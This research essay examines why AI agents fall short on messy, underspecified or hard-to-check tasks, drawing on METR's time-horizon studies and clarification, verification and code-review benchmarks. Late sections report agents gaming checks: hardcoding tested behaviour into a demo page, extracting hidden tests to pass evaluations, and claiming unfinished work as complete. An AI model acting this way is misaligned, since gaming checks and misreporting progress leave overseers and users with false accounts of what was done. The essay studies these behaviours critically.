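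The first reply to the hypothesis is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1 by cause. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. Recovering from mistakes is useful in any work, however messy. But failures in which the agent gave up or submitted too early rose from 8 for GPT-4 to 16 for o1, often because the agent had not looked at all the code or information it needed. That is close to the "information seeking" factor on METR's list. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that some skills carry over better than others.

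The boost may also be temporary. Kwa and colleagues think that training models to act as agents could explain the faster growth since 2024, and that this training might give a one-time gain from the easiest improvements. If so, the gap would widen for a while and then settle at a new constant factor.

Longer time horizons could shrink the messiness penalty, at least where it comes from missing context. New employees often need weeks to learn how a company works before they are of much use. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context in the same way. If learning the context is itself a long task, an agent that can manage long tasks should eventually be able to do it. This assumes that the context is recorded in files and messages, or that people will answer the agent's questions.

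### Looking for the pattern in newer models

The 2026 analysis described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks, found almost no tendency for four newer models to do better than task length predicts on the tasks that are easiest to check. One might expect such a tendency if training on checkable tasks shaped agents' abilities as strongly as described above. The factors in the analysis included whether an agent got useful error messages and whether the score was fine-grained enough to improve step by step. Measuring unexpected difficulty in a different way did not meaningfully change the result.

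This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. Every task in the suite has an automatic scorer, so a developer could train on any of them. The tasks varied in whether the agent could check its own work during the attempt, which is a separate matter. The author also had to widen the confidence intervals to account for testing many factors, which makes a modest effect easy to miss. Because the four models date from about the same period, their average can't show a change over time. The author suspects that the unevenness is easier to see outside METR's suite.

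MirrorCode offers a hint of it. Agents do better on this newer programming benchmark than on METR's main suite. METR has speculated that this is because MirrorCode tasks come with a precise, checkable specification, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. Both explanations fit the hypothesis, but two benchmarks can differ in many other ways.

### The late-2026 update and a new split

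The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues comes closer to the right kind of test because it includes work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. This gap was measured at only one date, so a second round with later models is needed to show whether it is changing. The task of designing evaluations may be slow to show a trend, since models could improve a lot before METR's staff judged any of their designs useful. The task of scoring philosophical arguments should reveal progress sooner, because models can presumably fall short of people by a larger or smaller margin.

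Newsroom America's account does not mention an updated comparison of the messier and cleaner halves of the task suite. One would be feasible, since METR publishes its analysis code and raw data and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the enlarged suite in its January 2026 update. Someone would first have to rate the added tasks for messiness.

A new split between cleaner and messier tasks could not rely on tasks under an hour, as the old one did. Under the logistic formula from the previous section, with a constant messiness penalty and average messiness scores of 1.5 and 5 for the two halves, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 63% of the cleaner one-hour tasks and 36% of the messier ones. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 94% and 83%. The gap shrinks from 27 points to 11 only because both success rates are approaching 100%. To detect a real change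 in the penalty, the split would need messy tasks long enough that the best agents still fail many of them.

Even a real change in the messiness penalty might be specific to METR's list of messiness factors, which favours things that gave models trouble in 2024 and early 2025. Some of that trouble came from temporary habits. In the experiment with scrambled file names, o1 succeeded 50% of the time on the scrambled version and 34% on the original, although people took 53 minutes on the scrambled version and 24 on the original. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The scrambled version didn't include the phrase, so the model searched more widely and found the report more often. A model without that habit would probably do better on the original, which would change the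 apparent effect of messiness.

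## Experiments that change what the agent is told

Experiments can isolate the effect of unclear instructions by keeping the task and changing only what the agent is told. Researchers start from a task on which they know an agent's success rate, remove or blur part of the instructions, and run the agent again with the same tests. Often they add a condition in which the agent can ask questions. This gives three success rates: *F* with full instructions, *R* with reduced instructions, and *Q* with reduced instructions and questions. The missing information costs *F* − *R*, and questions recover part of that loss:

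share recovered = (*Q* − *R*) / (*F* − *R*)

### The filtering of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient starting point because people have already checked its instructions for clarity. It is a subset of SWE-bench, which turns resolved issues from 12 open-source projects into tasks. The agent sees the issue and the code, and must produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a severe problem. At least one developer judged the description badly underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one judged the tests liable to reject valid solutions in 61.1%. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest.

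In one unsuitable issue, someone reported that a function ignored one of its settings and ended by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" The tests required a warning whose exact wording developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

GPT-4o's best success rate was 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on the filtered version. The rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the filter did more than remove harder tasks. But the increase can't be attributed to clearer instructions alone, because many of the discarded tasks also had unfair tests. Still, it shows that a benchmark can avoid the difficulty of vague requests through its choice of tasks, while developers have to deal with such requests at work.

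The filter also missed some cases. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. Memorization can distort experiments based on these tasks in the same way, since shortening an issue lowers a model's score less if the model has memorized the original.

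### How much questions recover

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarize the 500 issues, keeping specific terms but leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. In the condition with questions, agents had to consult a simulated user, a language model playing the person who reported the issue. The simulated user had the full issue and the locations of the files to change, and replied that it didn't have the information when asked about anything else.

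All six models did worse with the summaries and improved significantly when they asked questions. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These figures are *Q*/*F*, not the share of the loss recovered, although one of the paper's own summaries describes the 80% as a share of the gap. A model that asks nothing can still have a high *Q*/*F*. No model improved on its score with the summaries by more than 74%, so a model with a *Q*/*F* of 80% recovered at most about 63% of its loss.

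*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and larger jobs. Its 100 tasks were based on software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore recovered 62% of the drop in pass rate caused by incomplete requirements for Luna, and 52% for GLM.

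The loss in scores probably overstates how badly the agents misunderstood the jobs. The tests run the software through fixed commands and formats, so an agent can understand the client's business and still fail because it guessed a format wrongly. A task also passes only if every test passes, and tasks average about five requirements. If requirements succeeded or failed independently, Luna's scores would mean it met about 57%, 87% and 94% of individual requirements. On that scale, questions recovered 79% of the loss, so Luna may have learned most of what was missing and still failed many jobs over one remaining detail.

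GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of tasks after asking questions. But Li and colleagues ran only Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash in all three conditions, so it is unclear how many of Astra's failures came from missing information.

Asking is also easier in these experiments than at work. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client knows every requirement from the start, and another model checks its replies before the agent sees them. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request emerged after the first quarter of the recorded exchange. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is better suited to studying such delays because the researchers supply the missing information at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a run, whether or not the agent asks.

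These experiments are also limited to removing information that someone wrote down. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not use naturally vague issues because those have no verified complete version for comparison. Even the "full" instructions may therefore lack tacit project context, including unwritten coding standards.

### Not noticing the gap

The recovery figures depend on the agent asking questions. Li and colleagues instructed agents to clarify important details, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues required questions because models almost never asked otherwise. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether they asked anything in the first three turns. The prompts included a neutral one, which let agents ask if something was unclear, and a strong one, which described asking as critical to success.

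| Model | Prompt | Did not ask when given a summary | Asked when given the full issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of issue apart without asking more needless questions.

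Newer agents still often go ahead without asking. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on ambiguous tasks where the right first step was to ask a question. Across 495 runs, agents asked before changing anything in 56.8% and made changes first in 38.8%. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Some of those tasks may not have needed a question, so these rates don't measure how often agents noticed a gap in the instructions. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first and 16% where the user told them to act. That suggests agents respond more readily to an explicit request to check than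 to a gap in the instructions.

These benchmarks differ too much to show a trend from 2025 to 2026. How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its input. In *AM-Bench*, which tested five models with four harnesses, this rate varied more between harnesses than between models. Developers could therefore change how often an agent asks without training a new model.

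Someone has to answer each question an agent asks, so asking more is not always better. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of unnecessary questions, 17.3%, and reached the goal on 81.4% of unambiguous tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, 2.6%, and reached the goal on 94.2%.

Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) therefore scores the share of questions that address a real gap (precision) and the share of gaps the agent asks about (recall). It combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a task has four gaps and an agent asks ten questions, three of which each uncover a different gap, its precision is 30%, its recall is 75% and its score is 43%.

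Scale AI also used a version of this score to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model got better at seeking help and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over to other domains. This weakens one reason to expect the messiness penalty to grow, because once researchers have planted gaps in the instructions, they can reward questions automatically, and training on checkable work can then include asking for help.

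### Asking about the wrong thing

Agents asked 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

Agents can also ask for information that they could find themselves or that the user is unlikely to have. In Ambig-SWE, Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder obtained similar amounts of new information, but Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six.

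Unstated rules are especially hard to ask about. AM-Bench's agents received no replies, so its researchers estimated the value of their questions by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one question brings back all the missing information. Even with this assumption, asking recovered unfinished work but left most constraint violations in place. A missing goal can stop an agent from continuing and so give it a reason to ask, but an agent may not notice that a rule is missing. Some of AM-Bench's 73-point fall in compliance came from scoring agents against rules the researchers had removed from the instructions, so the fall shouldn't be read as disobedience.

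Even a relevant question may not help. In one PersonaCUABench task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. If the agent had checked the site first, it could have told the users what was available.

Agents also have to use the answers they get. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change and then searched the code for them anyway. It resolved 52% of issues when it had obtained the locations and 55% when it had not. Misunderstanding seems less common in SWE-Clar, where models misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

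### Guessing wrongly

An agent that doesn't ask may still find or guess the right answer. In Ambig-SWE, Sonnet 4 compensated for some missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. Such searches can be long and still fail. In AM-Bench, unclear or missing context made agents use an average of 66,600 more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, without improving success. Success fell more when information was left out than when it was ambiguous, whether the information concerned the goal, the context or the constraints.

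The danger of a wrong guess depends on what the agent has to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of widely used coding agents on vague instructions for operating software systems. It separately varied how clearly the instructions conveyed the intention, the target system and how much an action could affect. Uncertainty about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Cues about how far the effects could spread made little difference, although a careful engineer would presumably ask more questions when a mistake could affect many systems.

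*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that guessed the wrong box without asking for the sorting rule missing from their instructions. Someone who saw only the final choice might mistake the guess for finished work.

### Failing to look up available information

Sometimes the missing information is in a file that the agent has not opened. Kwa and colleagues observed this in 2025 in a task that involved experimenting with an API, an interface through which programs exchange requests. The instructions pointed to documentation in a local file, but agents typically guessed the API's addresses first and read the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to open a file without knowing its text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent use the standard command that identifies a file's encoding.

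No one seems to have directly repeated these observations with current models. The closest evidence is Gao and Chen's *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), which analysed 557 real coding sessions. Agents turned to documentation on their own initiative in 70.2% of cases and in response to a failure in 7.5%, which suggests that they no longer read it mainly after errors. However, 60.5% of their interactions with documentation involved instruction files for agents or agents' own working notes, and only 1.3% involved API references. The study also could not capture documentation that agents read on websites. Agents may now read documentation more readily in general but still guess at unfamiliar interfaces.

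*DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing user documentation, gives clearer evidence that agents still stop searching too early. Some decided before they had finished investigating that the job was only a rename or a single-page edit, then ignored evidence that it was larger. Others began writing before they had found the decisive information, much as o1 often submitted answers too early in METR's tests.

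### When less information helps

METR's scrambled-file experiment shows that a vaguer task can be easier for an agent. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research documents. METR replaced the opening words "According to the AR report" with a statement that the answer was in one of the available resources. It also changed the folder names to random numbers and gave the files uninformative names such as "final" and "my_file". People took about twice as long on the changed version, but o1 succeeded more often because it no longer searched for a phrase that did not match the report's name.

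METR changed the question and the names together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The new question probably helped o1 by removing the misleading phrase, while the scrambled names may have made no difference or even hurt. o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, but the size of this change is also uncertain. METR made about a hundred runs across the two versions, and if these were split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 35. The model's visible search behaviour is better evidence for the explanation than the difference in scores.

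*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a similar case in which the information given to the agent was accurate. The agent had to order a laptop with particular software through ServiceNow, a platform for managing business services. Without documentation, it found a direct ordering command and succeeded in seven tool calls. When it had documentation, it followed the standard procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. This required an extra step that the documentation did not clearly explain, and the agent failed after 19 calls.

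In both cases, the extra information directed the agent towards one approach, and the agent did not find a better one. METR's messiness score cannot capture this, because it treats every factor as making a task harder.

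## Tests of agents on tasks that give no feedback

Even with complete instructions, an agent may be unable to tell whether its work is correct. When a program fails a test, the agent can use the error message, but it gets no such signal when an argument in a research paper is weak.

### The value of a checker

A cheap check lets an agent try something, test it, repair what failed and test again. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task. If it can make five attempts and test each with a reliable checker, it fails only when all five are wrong, so its chance of success is

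1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Without a checker, the agent has to pick one of the five blindly and stays at 30%.

An unreliable checker removes most of this benefit. If 30% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also half of the wrong ones, only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%, of the accepted attempts are correct. An agent that submits the first attempt that passes will almost always end up with a passing result, so the check results give no sign that more than half of its submissions are wrong.

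Real attempts at the same task are not independent, because agents succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered on only 36. A perfect checker would have picked a correct attempt on 86 tasks, while a language model that scored the transcripts picked one on 74.

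In the failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues read in 2025, agents often had difficulty telling whether a solution was right when they had no software tests or answer-checking scripts. Half of o1's failures came from stopping early, which includes submitting a solution without checking it. Agents also could not test their guesses freely on the hidden-function tasks mentioned earlier, but those tasks required hard reasoning too, so their results don't show how much the lack of feedback mattered.

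### Experiments with different tests

Preventing coding agents from running code has had little effect on their success rate. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks and varied only how much project code they could run. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, a complete ban lowered the success rate by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

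The likely reason is that the agents' own checks were poor. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed solutions had passed the agents' own checks. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen, using the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks the empty list fixes the ordinary case, writes a test for that case, and sees the test pass.

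Memorization could also explain the small effect, because an agent that remembers a fix doesn't need to test it. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified. The model did equally well with and without running code. But the issues are older than the benchmark, so the model may have seen the fixes. It also solved only 10% of the tasks either way.

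Tao and colleagues had a separate agent write a test from the issue without seeing the repair. The repairing agent could revise its code up to five times but could not change the test. They also tried tests taken from the benchmark. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires larger changes.

| Source of the test | GPT-5.6 on Verified | GPT-5.6 on Pro | Qwen-3.5-35B on Verified |
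|---|---|---|---|
| No test supplied | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | not reported | not reported | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none, despite extra chances to revise its code. GPT-5.6's tests produced about half of the possible gain on Verified but only 6% on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro tasks require more separate behaviours, while each generated test focuses on one. If so, self-written tests help least on jobs with many requirements. The benchmark's tests, used in the last row, also help decide the final score, so that row shows the value of a check that matches the grader, not necessarily the quality of the code.

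Better models write better tests, but the tests still miss many faults. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), agents wrote tests for a change to a program's code. The best agents' tests passed on the new version and failed on the old one in 77.5% of tasks. When researchers planted small faults in the code, however, the top agents' passing tests caught only 55% to 57% of them. The share they missed, 43% to 45%, is close to that of the checker in the worked example that accepts half of all wrong attempts, though real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

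Feedback could also help an agent learn from one task to the next. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents draw lessons from failed attempts without seeing the official verdicts. In 20% to 32% of the updates they reviewed from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the agent had recorded as good practice something that contributed to the failure. In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, revealing the verdicts improved its understanding of its failures but gave only limited gains on new tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped much more. A verdict can therefore help an agent repair the current task without teaching it much about the next one.

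### Agents' judgements of their own work

Without an outside check, an agent has to rely on its own judgement. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that judgement is on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After an agent proposed a fix, a second agent built on the same model inspected the code and estimated the probability that the fix was correct. The last column gives the chance that a correct fix received a higher estimate than an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than random guessing.

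| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Correct fix rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Users can allow for overconfidence by discounting every estimate, but this doesn't improve a poor ranking. Suppose the agent in the worked example uses such estimates to choose among its five attempts. If the estimates follow a bell curve and rank attempts at one task as well as they rank different tasks, estimates that score 58%, the best figure in the table, would raise the agent's success rate from 30% to about 37%, compared with 83% for the reliable checker.

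Estimates made before any work began tended to rank the tasks slightly better, though the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking fix raises the reviewing agent's confidence. Asking the agent to search for bugs first reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect fixes about equally, so it did not help the agent tell them apart.

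The reviewing agents in this experiment could read the code but not run tests, so the results understate what an agent with full access could do. The models also date from 2025. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, reports that a separate, simple model gave better estimates on eight benchmarks by using features of an agent's whole run. Such a model presumably has to learn from runs with known outcomes, which are scarce for work that is hard to check.

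Newer agents still overstate what they have finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work that their own records showed was unfinished.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the resulting papers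 as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow, though they considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and a few minor findings interesting.

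The agents did receive feedback from AI reviewers, which they could consult throughout. In fifteen rounds of review, their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again with a different approach. The agent working on tables used small experiments to reject all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing in a paper that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

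A lack of feedback therefore can't be the whole explanation. A failed test often shows an agent something specific to fix. After a reviewer's rejection, the agent has to decide what to do instead, and these agents decided badly. They also broke easily checked rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence. They reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same faults, including experiments too small to support a conclusion, so the faults are less likely to be specific to one model or its software. Stronger models have come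 out since. The study also didn't test the same questions with a reliable checker, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped.

### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Giving an agent a checker can create the opposite problem. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive web table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. In some runs, the agents could use 222 tests of the table's behaviour and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

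The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests when the researchers scored them afterwards. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 used the tests and passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, however, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused library code, the scores did not change. For a programmer who wanted a library to reuse, an unfinished one from a run without tests would have been better in some respects than one from these seven runs.

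Some agents tamper with tests, though the agents in that experiment did not. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

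| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Even with automatic scoring, someone has to decide which passing solutions are legitimate. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

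*SpecBench* (2026) measures how closely an agent has fitted its work to the tests by holding some of them back. It compares pass rates on the visible and hidden tests for 30 programming tasks, which range from a program that reads JSON files to an entire operating-system kernel. Hidden tests can reveal a solution that works only on the visible cases, but they might not have revealed the missing library parts in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the demonstration page behaved correctly and the researchers had to examine the code.

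### What model-written graders can replace

A language model can take over much of the checking when the requirements are clear and it can run the finished work. Sun and colleagues built a system that derives a list of requirements from the task's instructions, without seeing the agent's solution. It then runs checks on the result and marks as unverified anything it cannot establish. The system chose correctly on 80 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, against 74 when the same model only scored transcripts. Some of the improvement may come from ties, because a task counted as correct if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed. The system also identified solutions that had gamed the benchmark's own tests.

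Scores without such checks distinguished poorly between transcripts. On the 36 tasks where the choice mattered, 139 of the 180 transcript scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores may still be useful in training. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that software tests give the same reward to every solution that passes, and that many tests used in training are written by models and unreliable. A model's score can distinguish between two passing solutions. But a developer who trains an agent on these scores also rewards it for exploiting the grader's mistakes.

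Rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, can make a model's judgement more consistent, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer used the conference's review form and raised many of the human experts' objections. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated both as similarly important. It was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

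Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize good research or reject everything. Testing this would require good and bad papers that experts had already judged. Model graders could then apply the experts' standards to far more work than the experts could read, but the standards would still have to come from the experts. Expert judgement is needed for code too, since a change can pass every test and still not be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

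## Human review of code that passes its tests

Contributors usually offer code to a software project as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging it into the main version. Tests can show whether the change gives the right results on the inputs tested. They usually don't show whether it duplicates a function the project already has, follows the project's style, includes its own documentation and tests, or will be easy to modify later. These are implicit requirements, which are standards the result must meet even though the instructions don't state them.

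An agent can often infer implicit requirements from neighbouring code. Tacit project context is harder to get because nobody has written it down. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who guesses a bug's cause from past bugs in the same package, quickly finds the code responsible, and knows the organization's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. Tests can show whether either fix works, but not which one the organization needed.

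### Requests from inside METR

METR's reweighting request was one of five real issues that Kwa and colleagues took from an internal project. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it in two, for a total of six tasks. Maintainers scored a solution 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. Contractors attempted four of the six tasks.

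| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Correct the reweighting | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the gap was largest on the commenting job. Maintainers finished that job in less than five minutes, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all 30 of their attempts. Language models can easily write comments, so the difficulty was presumably knowing what to write about each file.

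Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out what DVC (a program for managing data files) was, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Even so, the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, whereas the maintainers' times made the tasks look too easy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may therefore correspond better to the work of someone new to a project than to the work of someone who knows it.

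Six tasks from one project are very little evidence. The experiment also had no automatic score to compare with the maintainers' grades, so it shows the value of context but not how often maintainers reject code that passes its tests.

### Test results compared with a full review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of an AI agent's code, using 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read one submission for each of 15 issues. Four of these submissions had passed the tests, but the researchers judged none of the 15 ready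 to merge.

| Problem | Four submissions that passed | Eleven that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other faults in code quality | 2 | 7 |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough.

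Tacit context probably explains little of this result. Both projects hold their discussions in public, and the researchers checked that each issue could be solved without private knowledge. The agent mostly failed to meet standards it could have found in the surrounding code and documentation.

The sample is too small to estimate how often passing code is good enough. None of the four submissions was accepted, but the true acceptance rate could be as high as 60%. Both projects also have stricter standards than much ordinary software, and the researchers who judged the submissions were not maintainers.

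### A solution that passes and still needs work

In one of the stdlib-js issues, the agent had to write a function that returns part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several, so an ordinary function can split it. The issue gave the new function's name and its three inputs, and linked to a related function. The maintainers had written 26 tests in ten categories, including empty text, positions counted from the end, Hindi and Chinese text, and emoji with different skin tones.

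The agent's function lists the boundaries between visible characters. It uses the list to count the characters and convert positions counted from the end to positions counted from the start, then cuts the text at the right boundaries. The maintainers' version goes through the text and copies the wanted characters one at a time. The agent's version passed the tests, and METR's researchers considered the two functionally identical.

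They still found four kinds of problem. The agent had written new code to count the characters, although the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks that each input was of the right type. The tests supply only valid inputs, so these checks never affect the result. The submission also had too few tests, inadequate documentation and formatting errors. The researchers estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes.

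### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench solutions

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers and a larger sample. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what wrote them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The tasks were much smaller than those in the 2025 study. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

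The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as a reference rate:

adjusted score = share of AI solutions accepted / 0.68

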